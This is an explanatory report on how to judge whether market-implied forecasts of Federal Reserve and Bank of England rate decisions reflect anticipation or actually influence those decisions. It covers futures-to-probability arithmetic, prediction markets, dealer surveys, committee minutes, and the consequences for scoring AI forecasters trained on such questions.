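# Central banks and policymakers acting on market-implied expectations: judging whether forecasts help decide the outcome

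## What it means for a policy question to resolve according to the forecasts

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, usually by committee vote on dates it announces well in advance. Before each vote, traders bet on the result, economists answer surveys about it, and AI systems produce probabilities for it. Central bankers follow much of this, and many of them dislike surprising markets, since an unexpected decision can move bond, share and currency prices sharply. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of a rate decision may therefore affect the outcome, because the people who make the decision know the forecast and may take it into account.

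On 8–9 December 2026, for example, the rate-setting committee of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) decides whether to raise its main interest rate. The target range has been 3.75 to 4.00 percent since 16 September. A Reuters report in The Standard put the chance of a rise to 4.00–4.25 percent at about 85 percent as of 9 November, based on futures contracts that settle to the Fed's rate. The next day Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, argued that policymakers must follow through within a reasonable time on rises they have all but promised, because market interest rates would otherwise fall. By 3 December, according to CNA's *Dollar rallies on Fed rate hike expectations, safe-haven appeal*, traders had fully priced in a rise of at least 0.25 percentage points, with a 6.5 percent chance of a 0.50-point rise.

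If the committee raises the rate, the forecast will have been right, but the rise alone won't show why. Traders may have judged the economy and the committee well, or some members may have voted for the rise because traders expected it.

A forecasting question "resolves" when it receives its official answer. Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on events, runs a question on the Fed's January meeting. According to the rule quoted in The Rio Times' *Fed January Hike Odds Jump to 63.5%* (2026), the answer is the change in the upper end of the target range, taken from the committee's statement. The rule doesn't use forecasts, so saying that the question resolves according to the forecasts is a claim about what causes the committee's decision. The claim is true to the extent that a different forecast would have led to a different vote.

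### The rate and the committee

The policy rate is the interest rate that a central bank steers most directly. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, at which banks and similar institutions lend one another their Fed balances overnight. According to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, a change in this rate affects other short-term rates, then exchange rates, long-term rates and the supply of credit, and eventually employment, output and prices.

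The Federal Open Market Committee, or FOMC, makes the decision. It has twelve voting members: the seven governors in Washington, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven regional Reserve Bank presidents, who rotate. It holds eight scheduled meetings a year. The St. Louis Fed's *Introduction to the FOMC (Federal Open Market Committee)* describes the two-day meetings. A senior New York Fed official first reports on financial markets, and the Board's staff then present their economic forecasts. All the governors and all twelve Reserve Bank presidents give their assessments, whether or not they vote that year. They then discuss the options, and the voting members decide.

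The committee decides by vote, which matters when judging whether forecasts influence the outcome. In October 2026 it left the rate unchanged by ten votes to two, with Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack preferring a quarter-point rise, as The Rio Times' *Fed January Hike Odds Fall to 47%* (2026) reported. Five of the ten would have had to change sides to produce a rise, so a market price that strongly influenced only one or two of them would not have changed the result. Waller's speech is good evidence about one of the twelve votes, but weaker evidence about the committee as a whole.

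### Why expected rates matter more than today's rate

Households take out mortgages and firms borrow for years at a time, so the rates they pay depend on where lenders think the overnight policy rate is going. Brookings' *What is forward guidance?* (2023) quotes Ben Bernanke, then Fed chair, explaining in 2013 that investors can buy a longer-term bond or keep renewing a series of short-term ones, so the return on the long bond has to stay close to the short-term returns they expect.

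When a committee meets eight times a year, the rate it picks at each meeting applies for about a sixteenth of the life of a two-year loan. A quarter-point rise therefore adds under 2 basis points to the average overnight rate over the two years if lenders expect the committee to reverse it at the next meeting, but nearly the full 25 if they expect it to last. (Actual long-term rates also include a premium for the risk of tying money up, which this calculation leaves out.) Most of a decision's effect comes from what people infer from it about later decisions, and a good part of that effect arrives before the vote.

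NDTV Profit's *'Might Need To Shock'* reports that on November 18, 2026, the yield on two-year US government debt reached 4.83 percent, more than 0.8 points above the top of the target range that the committee had left unchanged three weeks earlier. Traders were pricing in rises in December and January and at least one more before the end of 2027. The yield rose 4.1 basis points after Waller called on television for a half-point move, though the committee had not voted on one. Once borrowing costs have risen in expectation of a decision, they are likely to fall again if the committee declines to act, so inaction also changes them.

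Central banks have long tried to use forecasts to influence outcomes. The Federal Reserve's *What is forward guidance, and how is it used* defines forward guidance as a tool for telling the public about the likely future course of monetary policy. The FOMC began including such guidance in its post-meeting statements in the early 2000s. Economists distinguish "Delphic" guidance, in which policymakers forecast their own behaviour without committing to it, from "Odyssean" guidance, in which they bind themselves as Odysseus did when he was tied to the mast. Odyssean guidance can have a larger effect on markets, but it leaves policymakers less freedom later.

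In a 2003 episode recounted by Brookings, traders' forecasts differed from what the Fed's policymakers intended. The Fed's rate was at 1 percent, and the committee was worried that inflation was too low. Traders nevertheless expected the Fed to raise rates as the economy recovered, and they bid up market interest rates. Bernanke, then a governor, complained at the August meeting that this was hurting the recovery. The committee responded by trying to change what traders expected. Eight of the eighteen members present objected, but Alan Greenspan, the chair, added a sentence to the statement saying that low rates could last for "a considerable period". The Fed did not raise rates until June 2004.

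A policymaker who finds that markets expect the wrong decision can close the gap by changing either the decision or the expectation. Someone who looked only at the final prices and decisions would see agreement in both cases. Changing the expectation is harder in 2026, since Kevin Warsh, the current Fed chair, told the Senate at his confirmation hearing that he does not believe in forward guidance. It is hardly possible close to a meeting, because Fed officials may not comment publicly on policy from 28 November to 10 December, while prices keep moving with new data (The National, *US Fed enters quiet period as policymakers see inflation broadening*, 2026).

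### Anticipation and influence

In this report, *anticipation* means that a forecast is right because forecasters understood the policymaker or the data well. *Influence* means that a different forecast would have led to a different decision, with everything else about the economy and the committee unchanged.

Traders had plenty of evidence from which to anticipate a rate rise in December. The US economy added nearly three times as many jobs in October as economists had estimated, and the odds of a December rise went to almost 80 percent, as Once (2026) reported in *October jobs shock seals case for December Fed rate hike*. Traders and committee members had the same jobs report. Then on 18 November the Fed published the minutes of its October meeting, in which "almost all participants" judged that further rises would likely be appropriate. After reading the minutes, a trader could have bet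 on a rise without believing that markets have power over central banks.

The forecast could also influence the decision, even as one of several reasons a single policymaker has. Waller wanted a rise because inflation was too high, and he also thought that failing to deliver expected rises would loosen policy. He might have voted for a rise on the first ground alone even if traders had expected none. Influence can also push a decision away from the forecast. Later in November, Waller said that the Fed might have to "shock people" with a half-point rise. A committee that picks a larger move because traders expect a smaller one is also responding to the forecast, and a forecaster who assumed that influence only confirms expectations would be poorly prepared for such a move.

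The two processes are hard to separate because both produce accurate forecasts. In an invented example, two committees each hold 100 meetings at which the published chance of a rate rise is 85 percent. The first committee looks only at the economy, which forecasters have judged well, and raises rates at 85 of the meetings. The second sees a weaker case for rises but hates to disappoint markets, and this tips enough close decisions that it also raises rates 85 times. If the published forecast for the same meetings had been 35 percent, the first committee would still have raised rates 85 times, but the second perhaps 55. That difference of 30 meetings is the forecast's influence on the second committee. Nobody observes it directly, because each meeting happens once, under one forecast.

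An observer learns even less from a single success. On 2 December, contracts on Kalshi, another prediction market, last traded at 98 cents on the dollar for a rate above 4.00 percent after the December meeting, according to The Rio Times. If the rise comes, someone who believes forecasts influence the decision and someone who believes they only anticipate it will both have expected it with near certainty, so neither will have much reason to change their mind.

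Someone who mistakes a forecast's influence on a decision for anticipation of it will credit the forecaster with an understanding of inflation and employment that it may not have, and will be surprised when it does worse at predicting a policymaker who ignores markets. The opposite mistake leads people to reject rate decisions as test questions, even though they are among the best available because they come often, on known dates, with an official answer that is rarely disputed.

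### How scoring enters

The problem has practical consequences when someone trains an AI forecaster on such questions. In outcome-scored training, a developer gives the system a question and the information available on some date, say 10 November, and the system outputs a probability. Once the outcome is known, the developer scores the answer and adjusts the system to make answers that score well more likely.

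Forecasts are often judged by the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for a December rise scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the rise happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

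The score is popular because, on average, it favours honesty. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 0.6 or 1.0 gives 0.20. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster cannot change.

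The argument assumes that *q* does not depend on *p*, just as a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. If a policymaker responds to the forecast, *q* does depend on *p*, and the score can also improve because the forecast has made the event more certain. If the true chance moves from 0.8 to 0.95 and the forecaster states 0.95, the expected score falls from 0.16 to under 0.05, although no one has learned anything new about the economy. The score does not distinguish between the two kinds of improvement. A forecaster who says 0.85 gets the same average score of about 0.13 for both of the imaginary committees above.

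A forecast's influence on a policy decision depends on whether it reaches the policymaker. The FOMC hears about market prices but not about a probability that an AI system produces during training, so that system has no influence over the Fed. It can still learn from decisions that futures prices helped to shape, and it can score well on them by staying close to those prices. A widely read AI forecast, or one that traders act on, could become part of what the committee hears about and so influence its decisions.

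### The order of work

Judging a particular question takes several steps, ordered so that a clear negative early on can make the later steps unnecessary. For example, if the policymaker never learns of a forecast, even indirectly, that forecast has no influence, however accurate it is.

1. Read the forecast. Establish what probability was public, on which date, and for exactly which outcome. "A rise in December" and "a quarter-point rise in December" are different questions.
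2. Find out whether the policymaker watches it, from briefings, minutes, speeches or votes.
3. Understand how it could move the decision. For a rate decision the fear of loosening policy by inaction is one candidate. For a budget or a tariff the route may be quite different.
4. Test that account against the record, looking above all for cases where the forecast moved and the economic case did not.
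5. Calculate the effect: by how much would the chance of the decision have changed under a different published forecast?
6. Choose a treatment. A developer may keep the question in the training or test set, drop it, or keep it and score it in some other way, and the right choice depends on what the AI forecaster is for.

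## Reading the expected decision from prices and surveys

The Standard reported an 85 percent chance, as of 9 November, of a December rise. That figure was calculated from the price of a futures contract, using a little arithmetic and several assumptions. Anyone who can repeat the calculation can see how much the result depends on each assumption, and can work out the probability for dates when no newspaper printed one.

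### From a futures price to a probability

Fed funds futures trade on CME Group's exchanges, and each contract covers one calendar month. According to CME Group's *Fed Funds Futures in a Post-ZIRP World*, a contract settles at 100 minus the average of the daily effective federal funds rate over that month. (ZIRP is the zero interest rate policy that the Fed followed from the end of 2008 to 2015.) The New York Fed calculates the effective rate as the volume-weighted median of the rates on each day's loans. The effective rate normally lies inside the committee's target range.

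Suppose that the contract for December 2026 trades at 95.97, so that the implied average for the month is 100 − 95.97 = 4.03 percent. The FOMC announces its decision on 9 December and a new rate applies from the next day, which leaves 9 days at the old rate and 22 at the new one. Assume that the old rate is 3.88 percent. If *r* is the rate that traders expect on average after the meeting, then

(9 × 3.88 + 22 × *r*) / 31 = 4.03,

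and *r* comes to about 4.09. The expected change, before rounding, is 0.211 percentage points. If the only possibilities are no change and a rise of 0.25 points, the chance of a rise is 0.211 / 0.25, or about 85 percent.

An error of one basis point in the price or the assumed current rate changes the probability here by nearly 6 percentage points. The effect is larger when a meeting falls later in the month. The July 2026 meeting ended on the 29th, leaving two days at any new rate, so a one-basis-point error in the July contract would have changed the probability by 62 percentage points. Analysts avoid this problem by using the following month's contract if the committee doesn't meet that month.

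For example, Barchart's *What Will the Fed Do With Rates Wednesday?* (2026), a market commentary from the morning of that decision, gives an implied average rate of 3.6325 percent for the July contract and 3.715 percent for the August contract. The difference of 0.0825 points is a third of a quarter-point move, which implies about a one-in-three chance of a rise. Mint's *What to watch for at the Fed meeting* reported roughly the same chance from futures the day before. Barchart's commentator nevertheless concluded from his prices that the market expected no change. He was describing the most likely outcome, but someone answering a forecasting question with a number needs the probability.

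On the same morning, the December contract was at 95.965, almost the same price as in the worked example. The effective rate was then about 3.63 percent, so that price implied more than 1.5 quarter-point rises by December. After the September rise, nearly the same price implies less than one further rise. An archived futures price is of little use to a question-writer without the effective rate on the same date.

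### What FedWatch adds

Many of the percentages in news reports come from FedWatch, a tool on CME Group's website that automates this arithmetic. The example above assumed a current rate, but FedWatch infers the starting rate from the contracts for neighbouring months. For December 2026, the November contract works well because the FOMC has no November meeting. According to CME Group, the tool assumes that the committee moves in steps of 25 basis points and that the effective rate moves in proportion. It then adds the probabilities of all target levels above the current one to get the chance of a rise.

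FedWatch and the hand calculation should agree closely for a single meeting at which traders expect less than one full step. Questions that span several meetings are harder to answer. CME Group's *The CME FedWatch Tool Aggregated Enhancement Explained* uses an invented case in which contracts for May, June and July imply rates of 5.125, 5.250 and 5.375 percent, with meetings in June and July. The example ignores the days of June before the meeting, so the chance of a rise in June is 0.125 / 0.25, or 50 percent. The tool's "conditional" view compares each month with its neighbours, so July adds another 12.5 basis points. Its "aggregated" view compares July with today's target range, which gives a total expected rise of 25 basis points.

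If futures prices imply a 50 percent chance of a rate increase at each of the two meetings before the end of July, the chance that the Fed will have raised rates by then could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. It is 75 percent if the two decisions are independent, 100 percent if the committee is sure to raise exactly once and only the month is in doubt, and 50 percent if the committee will raise at both meetings or at neither. The futures prices are the same in all three cases, so anyone estimating the probability has to judge how the two decisions are related.

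### What distorts the number

Traders use futures partly as insurance. A bank that would lose money if rates rose can sell futures, which gain value for the seller when rates rise, and it may do so even at a price that loses money on average. Sales of this kind push the implied rate above the rate that anyone expects. Macro Hive, a research firm, summarises an academic approach that splits the futures rate into two parts:

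futures rate = expected rate + term premium.

The term premium is the average profit that one side earns for bearing the risk. When the actual rate turns out lower than the futures rate, the gap may come from the premium or from a forecasting error, and one meeting is not enough to tell which. A premium of 2 basis points would lower the 85 percent in the December example to 73 percent.

Demand for such insurance varies. Mint's *Citadel Securities’ Fed Rate Hike Call Adds to Market Angst* reports that before the July meeting, traders hedged against a surprise rate rise in record numbers, and open positions in the August contract reached 967,136. Because of this hedging, the one-in-three chance of a rise that futures implied that week may have been somewhat too high as a forecast, though nobody can say by how much.

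A futures price also gives only an average, so a likely small move and a less likely large one can produce the same price. In the December example, at a given price, each percentage point of probability on a half-point rise lowers the implied chance of any rise by one point. If traders put 10 percent on a half-point rise, the same price of 95.97 implies a 75 percent chance of some rise.

The same difficulty affects the figures CNA reported on 3 December, when traders had fully priced in a quarter-point rise and saw a 6.5 percent chance of a half-point one. Those figures imply an expected rise of 26.6 basis points and no chance of an unchanged rate. But a 5 percent chance of no change, an 83.5 percent chance of a quarter-point rise and an 11.5 percent chance of a half-point rise give the same average, so "fully priced in" does not show that traders have ruled out a hold.

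Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, compare futures and Kalshi prices for the September 2025 meeting. Futures prices implied a 75 percent chance of a quarter-point cut if only two outcomes were possible. Kalshi prices implied a lower chance of that cut and some chance of larger ones. For the October meeting, Kalshi traders gave seven outcomes some chance.

Few people trade Kalshi's contracts on unlikely outcomes. Diercks and colleagues found trading volumes above a million for some interest-rate contracts and below ten for others. If nobody has traded a contract for several days, its last price may predate important news. Fed funds futures for the next month or two rarely have this problem.

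### Prediction markets, economists and dealers

Kalshi lists a series of contracts for each meeting, and each pays one dollar if the upper end of the target range finishes above a stated level. Subtracting neighbouring prices gives the chance of each outcome. On 22 July 2025, the contract for an upper end above 4.00 percent after the December 2025 meeting last traded at 40 cents, and the contract for above 4.25 percent last traded at 22 cents. The difference of 18 cents implies an 18 percent chance of a target range of 4.00 to 4.25 percent. This method doesn't require assuming how many outcomes are possible or averaging over a month.

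Surveys collect people's expectations directly. Before each policy meeting, the New York Fed sends its Survey of Market Expectations to primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the Fed, and to other market participants. Bloomberg collects economists' forecasts shortly before a decision, and the Blue Chip survey does so monthly. Respondents have no money at stake, so their answers contain no risk premium. But respondents may stay close to their earlier answers or to their colleagues' answers to protect their reputations.

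| Source | What it gives | How often it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed funds futures | One average rate for each month | With every trade | Needs assumptions to become a probability; contains a risk premium |
| Kalshi | A chance for each possible rate, for about four meetings ahead | With every trade | Thin trading in unlikely outcomes |
| Survey of Market Expectations | Chances for two meetings, most likely path for six | Once per meeting | Out of date after major news |
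| Bloomberg consensus | A single forecast for the next decision | Once per decision | No probability |

Sources can seem to contradict one another when they measure different things. Before the July 2026 meeting, StoneX's *FOMC Meeting Preview* (2026) reported that economists unanimously expected no change, while traders saw about a one-in-three chance of a rise. If every economist privately put the chance of a rise at 30 percent, all of them would still have answered "no change". The share of economists who predict a rise is therefore a poor estimate of its probability, and a question-writer who turned that unanimous survey into a forecast of zero would have misread it. Mint reported that prediction markets gave a slightly lower figure than futures, a more informative comparison because both figures are probabilities.

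### The Federal Reserve staff paper on Kalshi

The most thorough comparison is by Diercks (an economist at the Federal Reserve Board), Katz (a doctoral student at Northwestern University) and Wright (a professor at Johns Hopkins). They used Kalshi's trade records to build a daily probability distribution for the rate after each FOMC meeting since 2022. They took the last traded price of each contract and carried it forward on days without a trade. Stale prices can imply impossible results, such as a rate above 4.50 percent being more likely than one above 4.25, so they corrected these cases, starting from the most likely outcome and working outwards. The forecasts were less reliable when they replaced the last traded price with the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' offers.

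They used the mean, median and mode (the single most likely rate) of each distribution as forecasts and compared them with fed funds futures and the Survey of Market Expectations. They also considered options on SOFR, an overnight rate at which banks borrow against government bonds. SOFR was roughly 6 basis points above the federal funds rate in 2025, enough to shift the implied probability of a quarter-point move by 24 percentage points. The options also cover three-month periods that include more than one meeting. The authors concluded that Kalshi gives the better reading of a particular decision.

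On the day of the decision, Kalshi's median and mode had matched the outcome every time. Fortune (2026) dates that record from 2022 through June, which covers 28 scheduled meetings if it ended in June 2025. Futures missed by an average of 1 basis point, roughly the error expected if their prices implied an average probability of 96 percent for the quarter-point outcome that occurred.

The perfect record of Kalshi's mode is weak evidence of superior foresight. A mode earns a perfect score whether traders gave the right outcome a 99 percent chance or 51. Kalshi's mean, the proper counterpart of a futures price, missed by 1 basis point on average, as futures did, and its root mean square error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 3 basis points against 2 for futures. Diercks and colleagues also traced the mode's advantage over futures to one meeting, in September 2024, when traders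 were torn between a quarter-point and a half-point cut and those on Kalshi leaned towards the half-point cut that followed. Fortune (2024) reported that interest-rate swaps (contracts that exchange a fixed rate for a floating one) made the decision a toss-up two days beforehand. Leaving aside the emergency cut of March 2020, traders had not been so unsure about a scheduled decision since 2007.

A fairer test of probabilities is calibration, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Diercks and colleagues checked where each outcome fell within the distribution that Kalshi prices had implied 28 days ahead and on the day itself. If the probabilities are right, the outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles of those distributions. For Fed decisions they found no significant departure from an even spread, with p-values between 0.25 and 0.62,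 but with so few meetings the test could easily miss a moderate bias. For unemployment and headline inflation the distributions gave slightly too much weight to high values, which may reflect a risk premium.

The authors want policymakers to use Kalshi's markets alongside the surveys and futures they already have. They think the prices can show officials whether traders have understood the Fed's communications and how traders expect the Fed to respond to new data. The full distribution also shows how much weight traders put on extreme outcomes, which an average hides. The authors plan a public website with daily figures so that officials can track investors' beliefs. They also write, in passing, that "central bank decisions depend heavily on incoming data and market expectations", but the paper doesn't test whether expectations change a decision. The conclusions are the authors' own, not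 the Board's. If officials took up the proposal, bets on a Fed decision would more directly reach the people who make it.

### Long shots on Kalshi

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025), a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), examined more than 300,000 contracts from across Kalshi. Prices were informative and grew more accurate as a market approached its close, but they showed the favourite–longshot bias familiar from horse racing, where bettors pay too much for outsiders. A 5-cent contract has to win one time in twenty to break even before fees. Contracts below 10 cents won far less often than they needed to break even, and their buyers lost heavily. Expensive contracts won slightly more often than their prices implied.

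In their model, some disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities are enough to reproduce the pattern. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) reports a related habit in 41.6 million trades, where traders bet too much on "Yes" in markets that mostly settle "No".

For a Fed question, the correction matters mainly at the extremes. A price of 5 cents on a half-point move probably overstates the chance of one, while the 98 cents that traders paid on 2 December for a rate above 4.00 percent may be about a percentage point below the true chance of a rise. But both studies pool many kinds of market, and Diercks and colleagues found no clear bias in the Fed contracts alone. The pooled results therefore don't justify lowering a 35 percent price.

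### How accuracy falls with distance

Four weeks before a decision, futures prices have often been close to the rate that the Fed then set. CME Group compared the two using data from 2005 to 2009. Over the first 15 meetings, the average gap was around 2 basis points and the largest was 11. The average leaves out January and October 2008, when the Fed made emergency cuts totalling 125 and 100 basis points that futures had not anticipated a month earlier. The small average error is an achievement, because the Fed was changing its rate often, sometimes by 50 or 75 basis points. But CME sells the contract and has an interest in its reputation, and an average that leaves out the two worst misses doesn't show how far off futures are when the Fed makes an emergency cut.

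Diercks and colleagues plotted average errors out to 160 days before each meeting. At about 60 days, Kalshi did slightly better than futures. At 150 days, the average error of Kalshi's bettors was very similar to that of the professionals in the New York Fed's survey.

The September 2026 rise shows how large the misses can be. Barchart's commentator described the futures curve at three dates. In late April, less than five months before the decision, it showed no change in rates until at least August 2027. In June, it showed a single rise in 2026, at the December meeting. By 29 July, seven weeks before the decision, it pointed to a quarter-point rise in September, and the Fed made one. A forecaster who copied the curve would have given the September rise a very low probability in April and been nearly certain of it at the end of July. This is one episode, in a year of rising energy prices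 and a new Fed chair, so it is better evidence of how wrong futures can be months ahead than of how wrong they usually are.

Much of the improvement comes from economic data published in the meantime. In the Kalshi paper's figures for 2022 to 2025, a consumer-price report 0.1 percentage points above economists' consensus raised the expected rate after the next meeting by 3 to 4 basis points, equivalent to adding 12 to 16 percentage points to the probability of a quarter-point rise. Surprises in the monthly jobs figures had no significant effect in those years, though the October 2026 jobs report clearly raised the odds of a December rise. Which news moves the forecast depends on what the Fed is worried about at the time.

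Over longer horizons, the committee's own members predict the policy rate only moderately well. FXStreet's *The FOMC, Blue Chip or the New Framework* (2024) compared predictions of the rate from 2012 to 2024 and found an average error of 29 basis points for the Blue Chip economists and 21 for the projections that FOMC participants publish. Both groups missed the 2019 cuts. The averages probably make both groups look more accurate than they are, since the rate stayed near zero for several of those years and was easy to predict. Even so, the people who vote on the rate were wrong by most of a quarter-point move on average. A good part of the error in any early forecast must therefore come from events that had not yet happened, and reading the committee more skillfully would not have removed it.

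## Checking whether the policymaker watches the forecast

Finding out which forecasts reach a committee mostly means reading documents, which can provide three levels of evidence. The weakest is that staff show the forecast to voting members. The evidence is stronger if the central bank uses the forecast as an input to its own projections, because a different forecast would then have changed numbers that the committee discusses. The strongest is a voting member giving the forecast as a reason, as Waller did in November 2026. Strong evidence is scarce for large central banks, although weak evidence is easy to find.

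### Forecasts in the staff briefing

FOMC meetings open with a briefing from the manager of the Fed's securities portfolio, which the published minutes summarise. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for 28–29 July, the manager reported that investors mainly expected no change in interest rates, but prices implied about a one-in-three chance of a rise. Newspapers carried the same figure that week. The manager added that markets had fully priced in a quarter-point rise by September and another by the end of March 2027.

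The Federal Reserve's minutes show that before the September rise, the manager reported that both prices and conversations with investors indicated "high odds" of a quarter-point move. The December 2025 minutes show that the committee heard that investors generally expected a quarter-point cut, and it made one. At all three meetings the committee did what it had just heard investors thought most likely, but the same would happen if investors were simply good at anticipating its decisions.

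In September the manager attributed the rise in expectations partly to inflation data and partly to the FOMC's own communications. The expectations reported to the committee therefore partly reflected how traders had interpreted its earlier statements. Even a committee that didn't intend to follow the market would want to know whether traders had understood those statements correctly.

The summary of the July briefing mentions market pricing, conversations with investors and the New York Fed's survey, but no prediction market. A Kalshi price may still have reached committee members through the news or staff research. For a question that uses Kalshi prices, the minutes therefore show only that the committee heard about a similar forecast.

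### The New York Fed's survey

The New York Fed began surveying primary dealers in 2002 and a wider group of investors in 2014, and it merged the two surveys in January 2025 (New York Fed, *FAQs*, 2025). The bank's trading desk sends out the questions about two weeks before each FOMC meeting and publishes them at the same time (New York Fed, *Survey of Market Expectations*). Fed staff use the answers, alongside market prices, to judge what investors expect. FOMC participants do not help write the questions.

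The New York Fed gave respondents until 8 September, a week before the meeting, to complete its September 2026 questionnaire. It asked for the most likely policy rate after each meeting through June 2027, and for the probability of each quarter-point range after the September and October meetings and at the end of the year. It also asked what rate respondents would expect at the end of 2026 in nine scenarios, with unemployment and core inflation (which excludes food and energy) each half a point below, equal to, or half a point above the FOMC's June projections. The answers help staff tell whether investors expect higher rates because they expect more inflation, or because they think the Fed will respond more strongly to the same inflation.

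Staff can brief the committee on the results before it votes, but the New York Fed doesn't publish them until about three weeks after the meeting. A developer who gives an AI forecaster the July results for a question dated 27 July is therefore giving it information that outside forecasters did not have on that date.

In July, 63 of 65 firms answered the New York Fed's survey. On average, they put the chance of no change at the July meeting at 87 percent and the chance of a rise at about 13 percent, while market prices a week or so later implied a one-in-three chance of a rise. The gap was wider for September. Markets had fully priced in a quarter-point rise by then, while respondents saw only about a 34 percent chance of a rate above the July range.

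The gap may partly reflect the risk premium in futures prices, which Boyle, Crump and colleagues (2014), in a post for the New York Fed, give as a reason to consult surveys as well. It may also reflect timing, since the survey respondents had answered by 20 July, before the last week of news. The committee had two different forecasts for September and could not have followed both, so anyone who claims that the Fed "delivers what is expected" has to say whose expectation they mean.

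The summary that reaches the committee can also leave out information. The manager told members in July that the median respondent expected no change in rates that year or the next. On average, the same respondents saw a 43 percent chance that the rate would be higher by the end of 2026 and a 41 percent chance that it would be unchanged. A member who heard only about the median might have overestimated how much a rise would surprise these firms.

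Surveys also go out of date quickly. ForexLive's *Highlights from the New York Fed's primary dealers survey* reports that in late January 2017 dealers saw a 20 percent chance that the next rate rise would come in March. By the time the results appeared, after a strong jobs report, futures prices implied 36 percent. The Fed raised rates on 15 March. The January survey does not show what investors expected by then, so it is poor evidence that the committee ignored expectations.

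### Projections built on the market's path

A central bank has to assume a path for interest rates when it projects inflation, because borrowing costs affect spending and therefore prices. The Bank of England has traditionally used the path that markets expect for Bank Rate, its policy rate. Staff infer this path from market prices and feed it into their forecasting models, and the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets Bank Rate, then applies its own judgement to the results. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* describes the published forecast as a most likely path for growth and inflation with a fan of probabilities around it. The Bank has also based these projections on a constant interest rate.

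A reader can compare the two projections to estimate what interest rate would bring inflation to target. In an invented example, Bank Rate is 4 percent and traders expect cuts that would bring its average over the next two years to 3.5 percent. The Bank projects inflation of 1.7 percent in two years if Bank Rate follows the market path, and 1.4 percent if it stays at 4 percent. Lowering the average rate by half a point therefore adds 0.3 points to inflation. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, an average rate of about 3 percent would bring inflation to the 2 percent target.

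The committee has not announced any future decision, but traders can infer that it probably plans to cut rates further than they expect. If they then bet on more cuts, the next projection starts from a lower path for interest rates and comes out closer to the target. By the time the committee votes, prices may closely match its decision because traders moved them toward what the committee already planned to do.

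Suppose instead that traders expect such deep cuts that cheaper borrowing pushes projected inflation above the target. The committee then has a reason to cut less than traders expect. It is taking the market path into account, but doing so moves its decision away from the forecast. A projection built on market rates is therefore good evidence that a central bank watches the forecast, but not that it tends to follow it.

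The European Central Bank's staff projections also take future short-term interest rates from market prices on a cut-off date. But the Governing Council, which sets rates, does not have to endorse the projections. A projection that misses the inflation target is therefore a weaker signal at the ECB than at the Bank of England, where the committee that votes on the rate is also responsible for the forecast.

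Fed policymakers submit individual projections, each based on the rate path they consider appropriate, so nobody has to assume the market's path. Market expectations still affect forecasts through borrowing costs. According to the July 2026 minutes, bond yields rose largely because of expectations of higher policy rates, and the staff took financial conditions into account in their growth forecast at that meeting. Had traders expected lower rates, the staff would presumably have started from lower yields and forecast somewhat faster growth.

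### The Bernanke review

In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing body announced that Ben Bernanke would review the Bank's forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), made 12 recommendations. According to Today in the Markets, he judged the Bank's recent forecasting errors no worse than those of other central banks and independent analysts, although politicians had attacked the Bank for letting inflation peak at 11.1 percent.

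MNI reports that Bernanke wanted the Bank to modernise its forecasting technology and to stop highlighting a single central projection in a fan chart. He preferred scenarios, which show what would happen under different assumptions, such as energy prices staying high. Scenarios can show traders how the committee would respond to events, which a single projection based on the market path does only indirectly.

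He was more cautious about replacing the market path. He suggested that the Bank consider publishing its own interest-rate projection, but did not recommend basing forecasts on committee members' own views of future rates. Today in the Markets quotes him calling that an "aggressive approach" and "highly consequential". A London School of Economics blog post published before the review had argued for forecasts based on members' anonymous rate projections, as at the Fed, because markets had often been wrong about Bank Rate. The case against publishing a path is that the public may treat it as a promise, and that the nine committee members may not agree on one.

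Whether the Bank of England bases its projections on the market path for interest rates or on its own published path affects how to read a question about Bank Rate. If it uses the market path, a reader can check whether the Bank projects that the rates markets expect would bring inflation to target. If it publishes its own path, traders can copy it, so a later match between prices and decisions is weaker evidence that they understand the economy.

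The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review when it was published, saying it set "a clear direction of travel". According to MNI, the Bank accepted all 12 recommendations but planned to phase in the main reforms. Aikman and Barwell (2024), in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses from economists who follow the Bank, note that the Bank promised an update by the end of 2024. Anyone assessing a question about a later decision should therefore check the interest-rate assumption in the Monetary Policy Report that preceded it, because the method of early 2024 may no longer have applied.

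### Expectations given as a reason

The Fed publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting but full transcripts only after about five years, so evidence about a recent decision has to come from minutes, speeches and interviews. Faust (2016), in *Oh What a Tangled Web We Weave*, notes that in the minutes the Fed tends to call the whole group "participants" and the voters "members". If "several participants" worry about surprising markets, they may all be non-voters.

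Faust, who advised the Federal Reserve Board from 2012 to 2014, argues that speeches and minutes mostly set out the range of individual views and leave out how the committee will reconcile them. He sees the post-meeting statement and the chair's press conference as the main guides to policy.

Public statements alone can't reliably show whether a policymaker watches the forecast. In August 2003, the committee used its statement to try to persuade traders not to expect a rate rise. The statement, which Faust quotes, gave the risk of inflation "becoming undesirably low" as the reason for keeping rates down and did not mention traders. Only the record of the discussion shows that their expectations were part of the reason for the new wording.

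In this episode, the committee also noted the forecast of higher rates but did not raise rates to match it. The forecast did influence what the committee announced. A researcher who counted every mention of market expectations as evidence of following them would wrongly conclude that the committee followed the forecast when it set rates.

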